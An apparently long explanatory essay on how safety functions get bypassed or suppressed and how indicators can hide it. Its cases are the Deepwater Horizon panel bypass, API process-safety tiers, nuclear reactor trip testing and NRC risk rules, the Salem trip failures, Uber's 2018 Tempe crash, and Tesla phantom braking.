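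Another bypass on the rig may have mattered more. The control panel for the blowout preventer, a stack of valves for sealing the well, sat in an enclosure filled with clean air at slightly raised pressure to keep flammable gas away from its electrical parts. The panel was designed to switch itself off if the pressure fell, but this also happened when somebody left the doors open, so the crew had disabled the shutdown. The chief electrician testified that, according to a colleague, the shutdown had been off for five years and every rig in the fleet operated the same way. The U.S. Coast Guard thought gas might have reached an ignition source inside the panel, but could not establish what had lit the gas.

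The crew had a safety reason for the bypass as well as convenience, since a spurious shutdown would leave the drillers without that panel until they restarted it, possibly during a blowout. That is a good reason to redesign the shutdown, but it doesn't justify bypassing it for five years, during which it gave no protection, whatever its calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD).

### Which of these facts reach the company's statistics

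The oil and chemical industries have a standard way of counting such warnings. *Recommended Practice 754*, published by the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The first edition appeared in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the more serious consequences | A leak that kills a worker | Public reporting |
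| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak with limited harm | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stop short of Tiers 1 and 2 | Demands on safety systems, excursions beyond safe operating limits | Internal |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Whether staff finish safety repairs and other actions on time | Internal |

A safe operating limit is the edge of the range in which engineers have judged the process safe to run. Slides by Keim for the institute place both excursions beyond these limits and demands on safety systems in Tier 3, because in each case something stopped events that were heading towards an accident. Hours in bypass and overdue proof tests fit more naturally in Tier 4, because they describe the state of the protection and can be counted even when nothing happens.

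Because of this division, the public figures contain almost no information about weakened protection. Companies calculate their Tier 1 event rate by multiplying the number of events by 200,000 and dividing by the hours their staff worked. A plant with half its interlocks bypassed would have a rate of zero until its first serious release.

Tier 3 can also mislead managers who read it alone. A function in bypass never acts, so a plant that counts demands by counting activations will record fewer demands and fewer spurious trips as bypasses increase. At Bayer, an active temperature interlock would have kept blocking the feed valve, and somebody might have asked why. With the interlock off, the only sign was that the vessel was about 70 degrees too cold, which would have counted as an excursion if anyone had been checking for them. A drop in recorded demands indicates an improvement only if bypass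 hours have not risen over the same period.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, still offers its 2006 guide *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254), which deals with this problem by pairing indicators. For each important protection, a company chooses a leading indicator, which shows whether staff are doing the work that keeps the protection sound, and a lagging one, which shows whether the protection has failed. For a pressure trip, the leading indicator could be the share of proof tests done on time, and the lagging one the number of times the trip failed in a test or on a real demand. If staff do every test on time and the trip keeps failing, the tests are too infrequent or the equipment is poor. If the trip never fails but half the tests are overdue, the clean record is weak evidence that the trip works.

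### Under-reporting and managing the number

After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel criticized the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, argued that the panel seemed at times to confuse the distinction between leading and lagging indicators with the one between personal safety and process safety. A company can have leading and lagging measures of both personal and process safety, but it cannot judge its pressure trips, for example, from a low number of injuries from falls and cuts. The safety centre of IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, adds that leading indicators are vital for knowing what state a plant is in, but that they do not predict the future any more than lagging ones do.

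Under-reporting is a more practical worry, because many entries in Tiers 3 and 4 depend on people recording something that reflects badly on their own shift. A plant with few reported demands may have stopped writing them down. Keeping these tiers internal removes one motive for hiding such events, but outsiders then have to take the company's word. Automatic records help more, since a modern control system can store each trip and bypass with the time it happened. Investigators reconstructed the last hours of the Bayer vessel largely from such data. These records still need checking against the equipment. The Bayer data showed steam flowing through the vessel's heater, but investigators found the steam valve closed.

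Managers with a target or bonus tied to an indicator can also improve the number without improving the protection. They can have staff test the easy sensors first and leave the awkward valves until next year, which raises the share of tests done on time. Pairing the test rate with the failure rate makes this harder, because the untested valves should eventually fail more often. If no bypass may last longer than three days, a supervisor can renew the permit every third day, and the plant will have no overdue bypasses while the function stays off for months. Renewing permits no longer improves the number if the plant counts each function's total hours in bypass instead of expired permits.

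Neither remedy works for an unrecorded bypass. A technician can defeat some trips with a short piece of wire in a cabinet, and the control system may then show a healthy sensor. To detect the bypass, somebody has to open the cabinet and look, or proof-test the whole function from sensor to valve with the wire still in place.

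## Reducing reactor trips at US nuclear plants

A reactor trip, or scram, is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Control rods drop into the core and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. In a typical Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods up and draw their current through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either breaker cuts the current and drops the rods. Sensors in several parallel channels measure pressures, water levels and other conditions. When readings in enough channels pass their limit, the protection system signals the breakers to open. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

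Some trips respond to a real problem, such as the loss of a feedwater pump, and others are spurious, but either way the plant stops selling electricity. Over the last five years, US reactors have taken an average of about 11 days to return to full power after a trip, according to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log on an industry website. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses about $1 million each day it is idle. A few long repairs probably raise the average, so a trip caused by a false signal in a healthy plant should cost less than $11 million, but the owner still has a strong reason to prevent it.

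A trip, even a spurious one, also carries a small chance of a serious accident. Just after the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces roughly 6% of full power, enough to melt the core if nothing carries the heat away. Normally the steam goes to the condenser and the main feedwater pumps return the water. If either fails during the trip, the plant depends on its backup cooling. Preventing spurious trips can therefore make the plant safer as well as more profitable.

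The US nuclear industry has prevented a great many reactor trips, also called scrams. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), its trade association, reported that plants had reduced unplanned automatic scrams by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, found 92 scrams in the event reports for 2000 (NRC, 2002). The NRC put the number at about 50 for fiscal year 2007, when the country had about 104 reactors. NukeWorker has logged 779 scrams since 2011, including 19 so far in 2026. The 2011 to 2025 average was about 51 a year, or roughly one a year for every two reactors.

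These counts do not form a single series, because the 90% figure covers only automatic scrams, while operators started 40% of the scrams in the NukeWorker log by hand. Still, most of the fall clearly came before 2007. The NRC interprets the trend as a sign of far fewer safety problems, which is probably right, since a plant with fewer broken pumps needs fewer trips. But the number of trips does not show whether the protection system would work the next time it is needed.

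### The failures at Salem

On 25 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to the plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) to the NRC. The manual switch worked because it also operated a second release mechanism in the breakers.

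Both breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, on 22 February, and the reactor shut down only when the operators tripped it by hand. Control-room indications and computer data showed that the automatic trip had failed, but the staff did not realize it and restarted the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. The plant therefore ran for three days without a working automatic trip.

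The NRC's *Issue 75* traces the failures to the undervoltage relays, which receive the trip signal and release the breakers. Improper maintenance had worn them out. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, on the educational website What is Nuclear, adds that the plant lacked an adequate preventive maintenance programme and paid too little attention to the manufacturer's information. Because the same poor maintenance had damaged both breakers, the second provided almost no extra protection.

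Engineers call such an event an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS), meaning a fairly ordinary disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. A later NRC analysis noted that the Salem reactor was at relatively low power on 25 February. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, wrote that a failure at full power could have caused a very serious accident.

The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, and dealt with the plant's own problems before letting it restart. It also issued a bulletin requiring the owners of every operating pressurized water reactor to make sure their breakers would work. In July, the NRC sent all reactor owners a letter, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), which covered both the reliability of trip systems and plant management. The NRC later withdrew its demands for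 life testing and periodic replacement of the breakers.

Another demand was for a review of whether plants tested their trip systems often enough. Groups of reactor owners submitted analyses, some of which they had written to justify testing less often, and an NRC contractor checked them.

### Testing the protection channels less often

The best-known of these analyses, WCAP-10271, reached the NRC in February 1983, the month of the Salem failures. It came from the Westinghouse Owners Group, an association of utilities with Westinghouse reactors. The group revised its proposals after the failures.

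The owners complained that tests caused trips. To test a channel, technicians put it in the tripped state, where it counts as a vote to shut down. If the function needs two votes out of three, a single false reading from either of the other channels can then trip the reactor. A bypassed channel casts no vote, so both of the others must vote to shut down. Testing in bypass prevents most of these spurious trips, but during the test, one stuck channel is enough to block a trip the plant needs.

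The NRC's *Issue 112* lists the four changes that the owners wanted:

| | Old rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Routine test of a channel | Monthly | Quarterly |
| State of the channel during the test | Tripped | Bypassed |
| Time a failed channel may stay untripped | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Bypass time for a test when another channel has failed | 2 hours | 4 hours |

WCAP-10271 estimated how these changes would affect both failures to trip and unnecessary trips. The trip system would fail on an extra 4 in every 10 million demands, which would add 5 core melts per 100 million reactor-years. Fewer unnecessary trips would prevent 7 core melts over the same period. On balance, the owners would test less and have 2 fewer core melts over that period.

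That small improvement is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the owners had overestimated the benefit by half, or if the harm were 50% greater than they thought, the changes would make the plants slightly more dangerous. The NRC sensibly concluded that there was "essentially no change in risk" and that the saving would be large. Testing the channels took 3,120 hours of work per reactor each year, and quarterly tests would save about two-thirds of that, or roughly one person's working year. At $100,000 per reactor each year, the industry would save about $160 million over the remaining lives of the 61 reactors, which had an average of 26 years left to run.

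No operating record could confirm an increase as small as 4 in 10 million, because by the rule of three it would take more than 7 million demands without a failure to show that the failure rate was even that low. Even if US reactors had tripped successfully 10,000 times before the two failures at Salem, those failures would imply a rate of about 2 in 10,000, or 500 times the estimated increase. The estimate could still be right, because testing sensor channels every month would not have repaired worn breakers. But the quality of maintenance mattered far more than whether the channels were tested monthly or quarterly.

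The NRC accepted WCAP-10271, with limitations, in February 1985. A request from the Vogtle plant in Georgia shows how time limits worked under the later rules. After a spurious trip, Georgia Power (1994) asked for permission to bypass a failed channel while repairing it, as it already could for tests. The bypass could last at most six hours, after which staff had to put the channel in the tripped state. One more false signal could then stop the plant, so the owner had a good reason to finish the repair in time. An ordinary bypass gives the owner no such incentive, because it makes trips less likely while it lasts.

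According to a record of the TSTF, an industry task force on operating rules, NRC staff also recommended revised bypass times in 2002 for testing the trip breakers and for maintaining their undervoltage mechanisms, the part that had failed at Salem. An analysis supported each change, but small changes can add up to a large one, so the NRC also needed a way to judge them together.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174

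The procedure is in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). A probabilistic risk assessment is a model of the sequences of failures that could damage the core. Adding up their frequencies gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year. Owners may choose to use the guide when they want a licence change that needs the NRC's approval, but they have to justify any risk calculation they rely on.

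The owner begins by describing the change, the equipment it affects and the original reason for the requirement. The engineering analysis comes next, then a plan for introducing and monitoring the change, and finally the application itself. The change should satisfy five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, meaning that the plant still has several successive layers of protection.
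3. It leaves sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals, which aim to keep the risk from reactors to 0.1% of the other risks people face.
5. The owner monitors the effects.

The fourth principle has numerical limits:

| Added core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 100 in a million |
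| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the total is below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, applies to accidents that would release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby could get to safety. The NRC says it blurred the boundaries on purpose because the models are too approximate for sharp ones. It examines a request more closely as the numbers approach a limit. But where owners may approve their own changes, they cannot count a limit as met if their figures exceed it.

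A change must satisfy the other four principles as well as the limits. An owner may combine several changes so that improvements offset increases in risk, but may not, for example, accept more risk from a fairly common event such as a broken steam generator tube in exchange for better protection against a rare earthquake. The NRC chose a stricter policy than letting owners drop every measure that was not necessary for adequate protection, because new safety problems were still emerging in a mature industry.

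Earlier changes also count, and ideally the owner's risk model already includes them. For any approved or pending change that the model leaves out, the owner should report the calculated effect on risk, any non-numerical arguments, any compensating measures and the results of monitoring. The guide sets no separate limit for the total. An owner could therefore make nine changes that each add 0.9 in a million, for a total of 8.1 in a million, and each would still fall in the most lenient category. The reporting requirement at least lets the NRC see the total. Owners can also list changes that reduced risk, to show that they don't use the model only to justify weaker protection.

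After the change takes effect, the owner must track whether the equipment performs as well as the analysis assumed, find the causes of failures and correct them before they reduce safety. If the analysis is uncertain or the change affects many parts of the plant, the NRC expects the owner to introduce the change gradually. The owner keeps the monitoring results on site for inspectors and does not have to send them to the NRC, so outsiders may never see them, as with the internal safety indicators of chemical plants.

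The guide also states that risk models cannot yet account for organizational performance. This is a serious gap, because Salem's breakers failed because of poor maintenance and the plant's staff then overlooked the failure. Monitoring is the main remedy, provided someone acts on the results.

The guide does not cover changes that owners may make without asking the regulator. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing rules in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026). Under the proposal, an owner could use a risk calculation to show that such a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in the chance of an accident or malfunction. This would give owners a more consistent test than engineering judgement alone, but no regulator would have to check the calculation before the change took effect.

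### One change worked through

Suppose an owner wants to test a reactor's trip channels every three months instead of every month. The plant's total core damage frequency is 40 in a million per year. The trip system fails on 10 in a million demands, almost always because of a shared fault that stays hidden until the next test. Tripling the interval therefore triples the failure rate to 30 in a million. The reactor needs to trip once every two years, and one failed trip in five would damage the core. The longer interval adds

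(30 − 10) in a million × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 in a million per year.

Monthly tests also cause one spurious trip every ten years. Quarterly tests would prevent two-thirds of these, or about 0.067 trips a year. If each trip has a 3-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, fewer trips would lower the annual risk of core damage by 0.2 in a million. The net increase in that risk is 1.8 in a million, so the NRC would consider the request only if the plant's total core damage risk were below 100 in a million a year. If one core-damaging accident in twenty led to a large early release, the annual risk of such a release would rise by 0.09 in a million, just inside the most lenient category.

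The owner must also count two earlier changes, not yet included in the model, that added 3 and 4 in a million. This brings the total to 48.8 in a million, which is still acceptable. But the three changes together have added 8.8 in a million, almost the most the NRC would normally consider for a single change. The NRC might well ask whether the owner could get most of the benefit at a lower risk. Testing every two months would add only 0.85 in a million after subtracting the risk avoided by having fewer spurious trips.

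The owner must still address the other principles. The instruments may drift further in three months than in one, so the engineers have to show that a drifting channel would still trip the reactor early enough. They also have to consider whether a single maintenance error could now disable several channels for longer.

The owner then monitors whether failures match the rate assumed in the analysis. Suppose the plant has 40 channels and the analysis assumed 0.05 hidden failures per channel each year, or about two a year in total. If that rate were right, the chance of tests finding six or more in the first year would be only about 2%. If they do find six, and shared faults have also become three times as common, the longer interval is adding 6 in a million instead of 2, and the owner should return to more frequent tests while looking for the cause.

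### Scrams per 7,000 hours

Since April 2000, the NRC has also used the number of scrams as a public indicator of each plant's performance. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours critical in the same period

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction is sustaining itself, and 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% capacity. A plant with three scrams in 8,000 critical hours scores 2.6. A fourth scram would bring it to 3.5 and move it from green to white:

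| Score | Colour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | No additional oversight |
| Above 3 | White | Oversight may increase |
| Above 6 | Yellow | The NRC takes specific action |
| Above 25 | Red | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The NRC set the first threshold so that about 95% of plants would have been green on their past records. That threshold has not changed, and a plant can now scram about six times as often as the average and stay green. The NRC used risk models to set the other two thresholds, choosing the scores at which core damage frequency would rise by 10 and by 100 in a million. The smaller increase is also the upper limit in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Taken at face value, the two thresholds imply that each extra scram a year adds about 5 in a million to the core damage frequency.

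The count includes manual scrams. Some in the industry thought this dangerous because it could send operators and managers the wrong message, according to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000). An operator who sees a problem developing might wait a little longer before tripping the reactor, to keep the plant's score down. Such a delay could be dangerous when, as at Salem, only a manual trip works.

The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead, meaning any unplanned shutdown that took no more than 15 minutes and was made in response to abnormal conditions, whatever method the operators used. Thirteen plants tried the new measure for six months from October 2000 and reported the same eight events under both definitions. The NRC then checked the 92 scrams of 2000 and found 13 that the new measure would probably have missed. A simple clarification of the definition would have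 captured six of them, but nobody found one that would capture the other seven. The NRC also concluded that the replacement would not remove the incentive to delay a manual trip, and it kept the old indicator.

The NRC had good reason to reject the replacement, but its trial could not show whether the existing indicator makes operators hesitate. The NRC still judged the thirteen plants by the existing indicator during the trial, so their operators had the same incentives as before. A count of scrams may also miss hesitation that ends safely. Operators have triggered a large share of scrams manually since 2011, which is mildly reassuring, but that share doesn't show how long they waited.

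A related indicator tracks how well plants cope after a scram by counting scrams with complications, such as a loss of main feedwater or trouble controlling the nuclear reaction. NEI now wants the NRC to abolish it. NEI's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argues that the main indicator already includes these events, that inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, and that the definition keeps causing disputes. Four of the eight questions that plants have submitted about the indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

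The point about inspections is fair, and the NRC acknowledges that it could not tie the indicator's threshold to a level of risk. But when the NRC tested the indicator on events from 2003 to 2006, the indicator picked out every scram that the agency had separately classed as a possible accident precursor or sent a special inspection to investigate, where there was enough data. The main indicator also counts those scrams, but gives them the same weight as a spurious trip after which everything worked.

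## Uber's suppressed emergency braking and the 2018 Tempe crash

At Salem, operators shut the reactor down by hand after the automatic trip failed. Uber similarly designed its self-driving test cars to depend on a human operator. If the software calculated that only hard braking would prevent a crash, it suppressed braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the operator of one of these cars was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

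The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed an experimental driving system in a Volvo XC90. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, and Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk.

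### From detection to impact

The driving system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a presumed goal, such as following its lane.

Two rules made these predictions unreliable. Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and predicted they would stay where they were.

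| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
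| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; an alarm sounds |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

The system had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not designed it to predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

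### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system began "action suppression", withholding braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no warning that suppression had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

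If the hazard remained after one second and the car could still avoid a crash within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually, leaving only the operator to prevent the crash. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The one-second delay probably did not decide the outcome by itself. When suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Under the jerk limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within both limits would still have left an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Removing the delay alone would have slowed the car even less, because the system would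 have sounded its alarm a second earlier and then braked gradually.

Uber had some reason to fear false alarms. Its records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but a car that stops hard for no visible reason is at risk of being rear-ended. The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable in an experimental system. They objected to combining this with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, because the combination left fewer layers of protection.

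The commentary *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* argues that false positives become rare very close to an object, so a car should use emergency braking there even if it cannot do so earlier. This is convincing when the doubt is about where a person will walk, because that doubt shrinks as the car approaches, but less so when the object may not exist. Uber engineers told Business Insider that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving obstacles, though Uber denied that its cars stopped for shadows.

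### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber had them switch off whenever its own system was driving. Fortune (2018), reporting on the preliminary findings, said the aim was to reduce "erratic behavior". According to the final report, Uber did this because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

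Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have started at 1.4 seconds. Even when the operator did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

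Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the top speed at which the system was designed to protect pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The Volvo system would therefore probably have saved Herzberg or made the impact much less severe, though 17 out of 20 does not mean she would have had an 85% chance of survival.

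### One operator as the backup

With the Volvo system off and its own braking restricted, Uber relied on the operator in the most serious emergencies. Its procedures required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They also had to log unusual events on a tablet.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second person had sat in the passenger seat to do the logging. Uber then merged the two jobs, saying that the tablet had made logging simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Its competitor, GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

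An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. But people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and they tend to get worse at it as the automation improves. The operator had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. On the trip that ended in the crash, she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

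If a danger had required an instant response at a random moment, the operator would have been looking down about one time in three. A safety function in a chemical plant with that failure rate would fall well short of SIL 1, which allows at most one failure in ten demands. The comparison is harsh, since most of her glances were short and many dangers develop slowly enough for a driver to look up. It also rests on a single trip.

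Every test car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have checked how well its operators were watching the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem, and kept no record of how often they checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, then dismissed nine and retrained the others. Tempe alone had 254 operators, and with so little checking, Uber should have suspected many more violations. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

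The unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and nobody there had the sole job of assessing the risks of road testing. The head of operations also served as safety manager. The NTSB does not describe anything at Uber like a chemical plant's bypass permit, or mention any estimate of how many real emergencies the delay would make worse.

Days before the crash, manager Robbie Miller emailed executives to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents" (Fortune, 2018). He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. That rate is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's count of 37 incidents in 18 months, unless many of his cases happened while people were driving, which the NTSB's count excludes.

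The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this list omits the driving system itself, including a delay that Uber had built in deliberately. That is a fair criticism of the list, but the NTSB found separately that the restriction on emergency braking made testing more dangerous.

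### Was Uber preparing a smooth ride for its chief executive?

In May 2018, The Information reported that Uber had tuned its software to react less to objects such as plastic bags and had gone too far, according to Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw*. The NTSB's timeline doesn't support that explanation. The system predicted Herzberg's path wrongly and then suppressed braking, rather than dismissing her as harmless debris.

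That November, Business Insider published a more detailed account based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The employees said the unit's leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, would close it, and wanted to impress him with a ride planned for around April 2018. In November 2017, a product document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. Uber restored some of the ability to swerve within weeks, but not the hard braking.

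There is good evidence that the unit was under pressure to show a smooth ride. The New York Times had already reported, in a story quoted by Boing Boing (2018), that the Arizona team saw the chief executive's visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted a ride without human intervention. Uber had also been counting bad experiences, including hard braking, since at least March 2017. On one road in Arizona, the cars then averaged one every two miles, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. At that rate, a car would have had five or six on the 11-mile Tempe loop, so a target of one per ride was demanding.

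The evidence that this pressure led Uber to suppress emergency braking is much weaker. It consists mainly of the two-day gap and the opinions of unnamed employees, some of whom blamed poor communication between teams instead. The target was for a public demonstration at the end of the year, not for the chief executive's ride. The engineers gave a safety reason in their email, that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. The NTSB's report doesn't mention a demonstration ride. Khosrowshahi told staff that the article was not a true reflection of the unit but conceded that "we have screwed up", according to the transcript in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

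The demonstration may have made the engineers' decision more welcome, but Uber's own explanation to the NTSB is enough to show that it gave up protection to reduce false alarms.

Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Like the rest of the industry, it had treated miles driven without human help as a sign of quality, which can discourage operators from taking over. California's public reporting rules may have a similar effect. Companies testing there must report every year how often their systems disengage, and critics cited by the NTSB warn that a developer could improve its figure by raising the threshold for disengaging.

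### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with these changes:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Hard braking when a crash is unavoidable | No | Yes |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off | On |
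| Earlier positions of a reclassified object | Discarded | Kept |
| Jaywalking as a possible goal | No | Yes |
| Operators in each car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional video review | Automatic alerts to the operator and a supervisor |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It solved the radar conflict by moving its own radars to another frequency, and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. The technical obstacles to keeping the Volvo system on were real, but Uber overcame them within nine months.

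Keeping a record of an object's earlier positions improves detection itself, so it can reduce missed dangers without causing more false alarms. Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before.

Uber shortened the suppression period in stages before removing it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. That is encouraging, but the cars were driving at no more than 25 mph. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, so far fewer situations call for emergency braking at the lower speed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the new software would brake unnecessarily at the speed of the Tempe crash.

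Uber also set up a safety department independent of the development teams and hired experienced people to run it. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. The company began building a safety management system, a formal way of identifying risks and checking that precautions against them work, and expected to complete it by 2024.

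## Tesla's phantom braking and the US emergency-braking rule

Uber held back the brakes of its own test cars, while Tesla changed the software of cars its customers were already driving. Many owners had complained of phantom braking, in which the car slows sharply on the highway for no visible reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets safety standards for cars and can force recalls, investigated the problem for more than four years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything.

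### The phantom-braking investigation

The investigation, PE22002, covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. In its closing document, NHTSA (2026) counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. Owners had sent most of them to Tesla and 1,182 directly to the agency. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on a sunny day with shadows on the road. The driver saw nothing ahead and pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

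The fault appeared only when the driver was using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, or Tesla's more advanced assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. NHTSA distinguished the fault from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which monitors for collisions whether or not cruise control is on and gives an audible and visible warning when it intervenes. The complaints therefore don't show that Tesla's AEB was too sensitive, and a change to the cruise control would not necessarily have affected AEB.

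A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds decelerates at about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the level that Uber's software treated as an emergency. If another car is following two seconds behind at 70 mph, the 63-metre gap shrinks by about 7 metres during the slowdown and by another 7 metres each second after that, so the second driver has about ten seconds to react. A tailgater half a second behind has about three. These times are consistent with the absence of collisions, though a distracted tailgater would have little time to react.

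By the rule of three, 25,900 slowdowns without a collision would put the risk below about one in 8,600 per slowdown. This estimate assumes that drivers whose cars were hit were as likely to report the fault as other drivers. It also assumes that the reports are independent, which they are not if some owners reported many events. Even so, the record supports NHTSA's conclusion that the demonstrated hazard was low.

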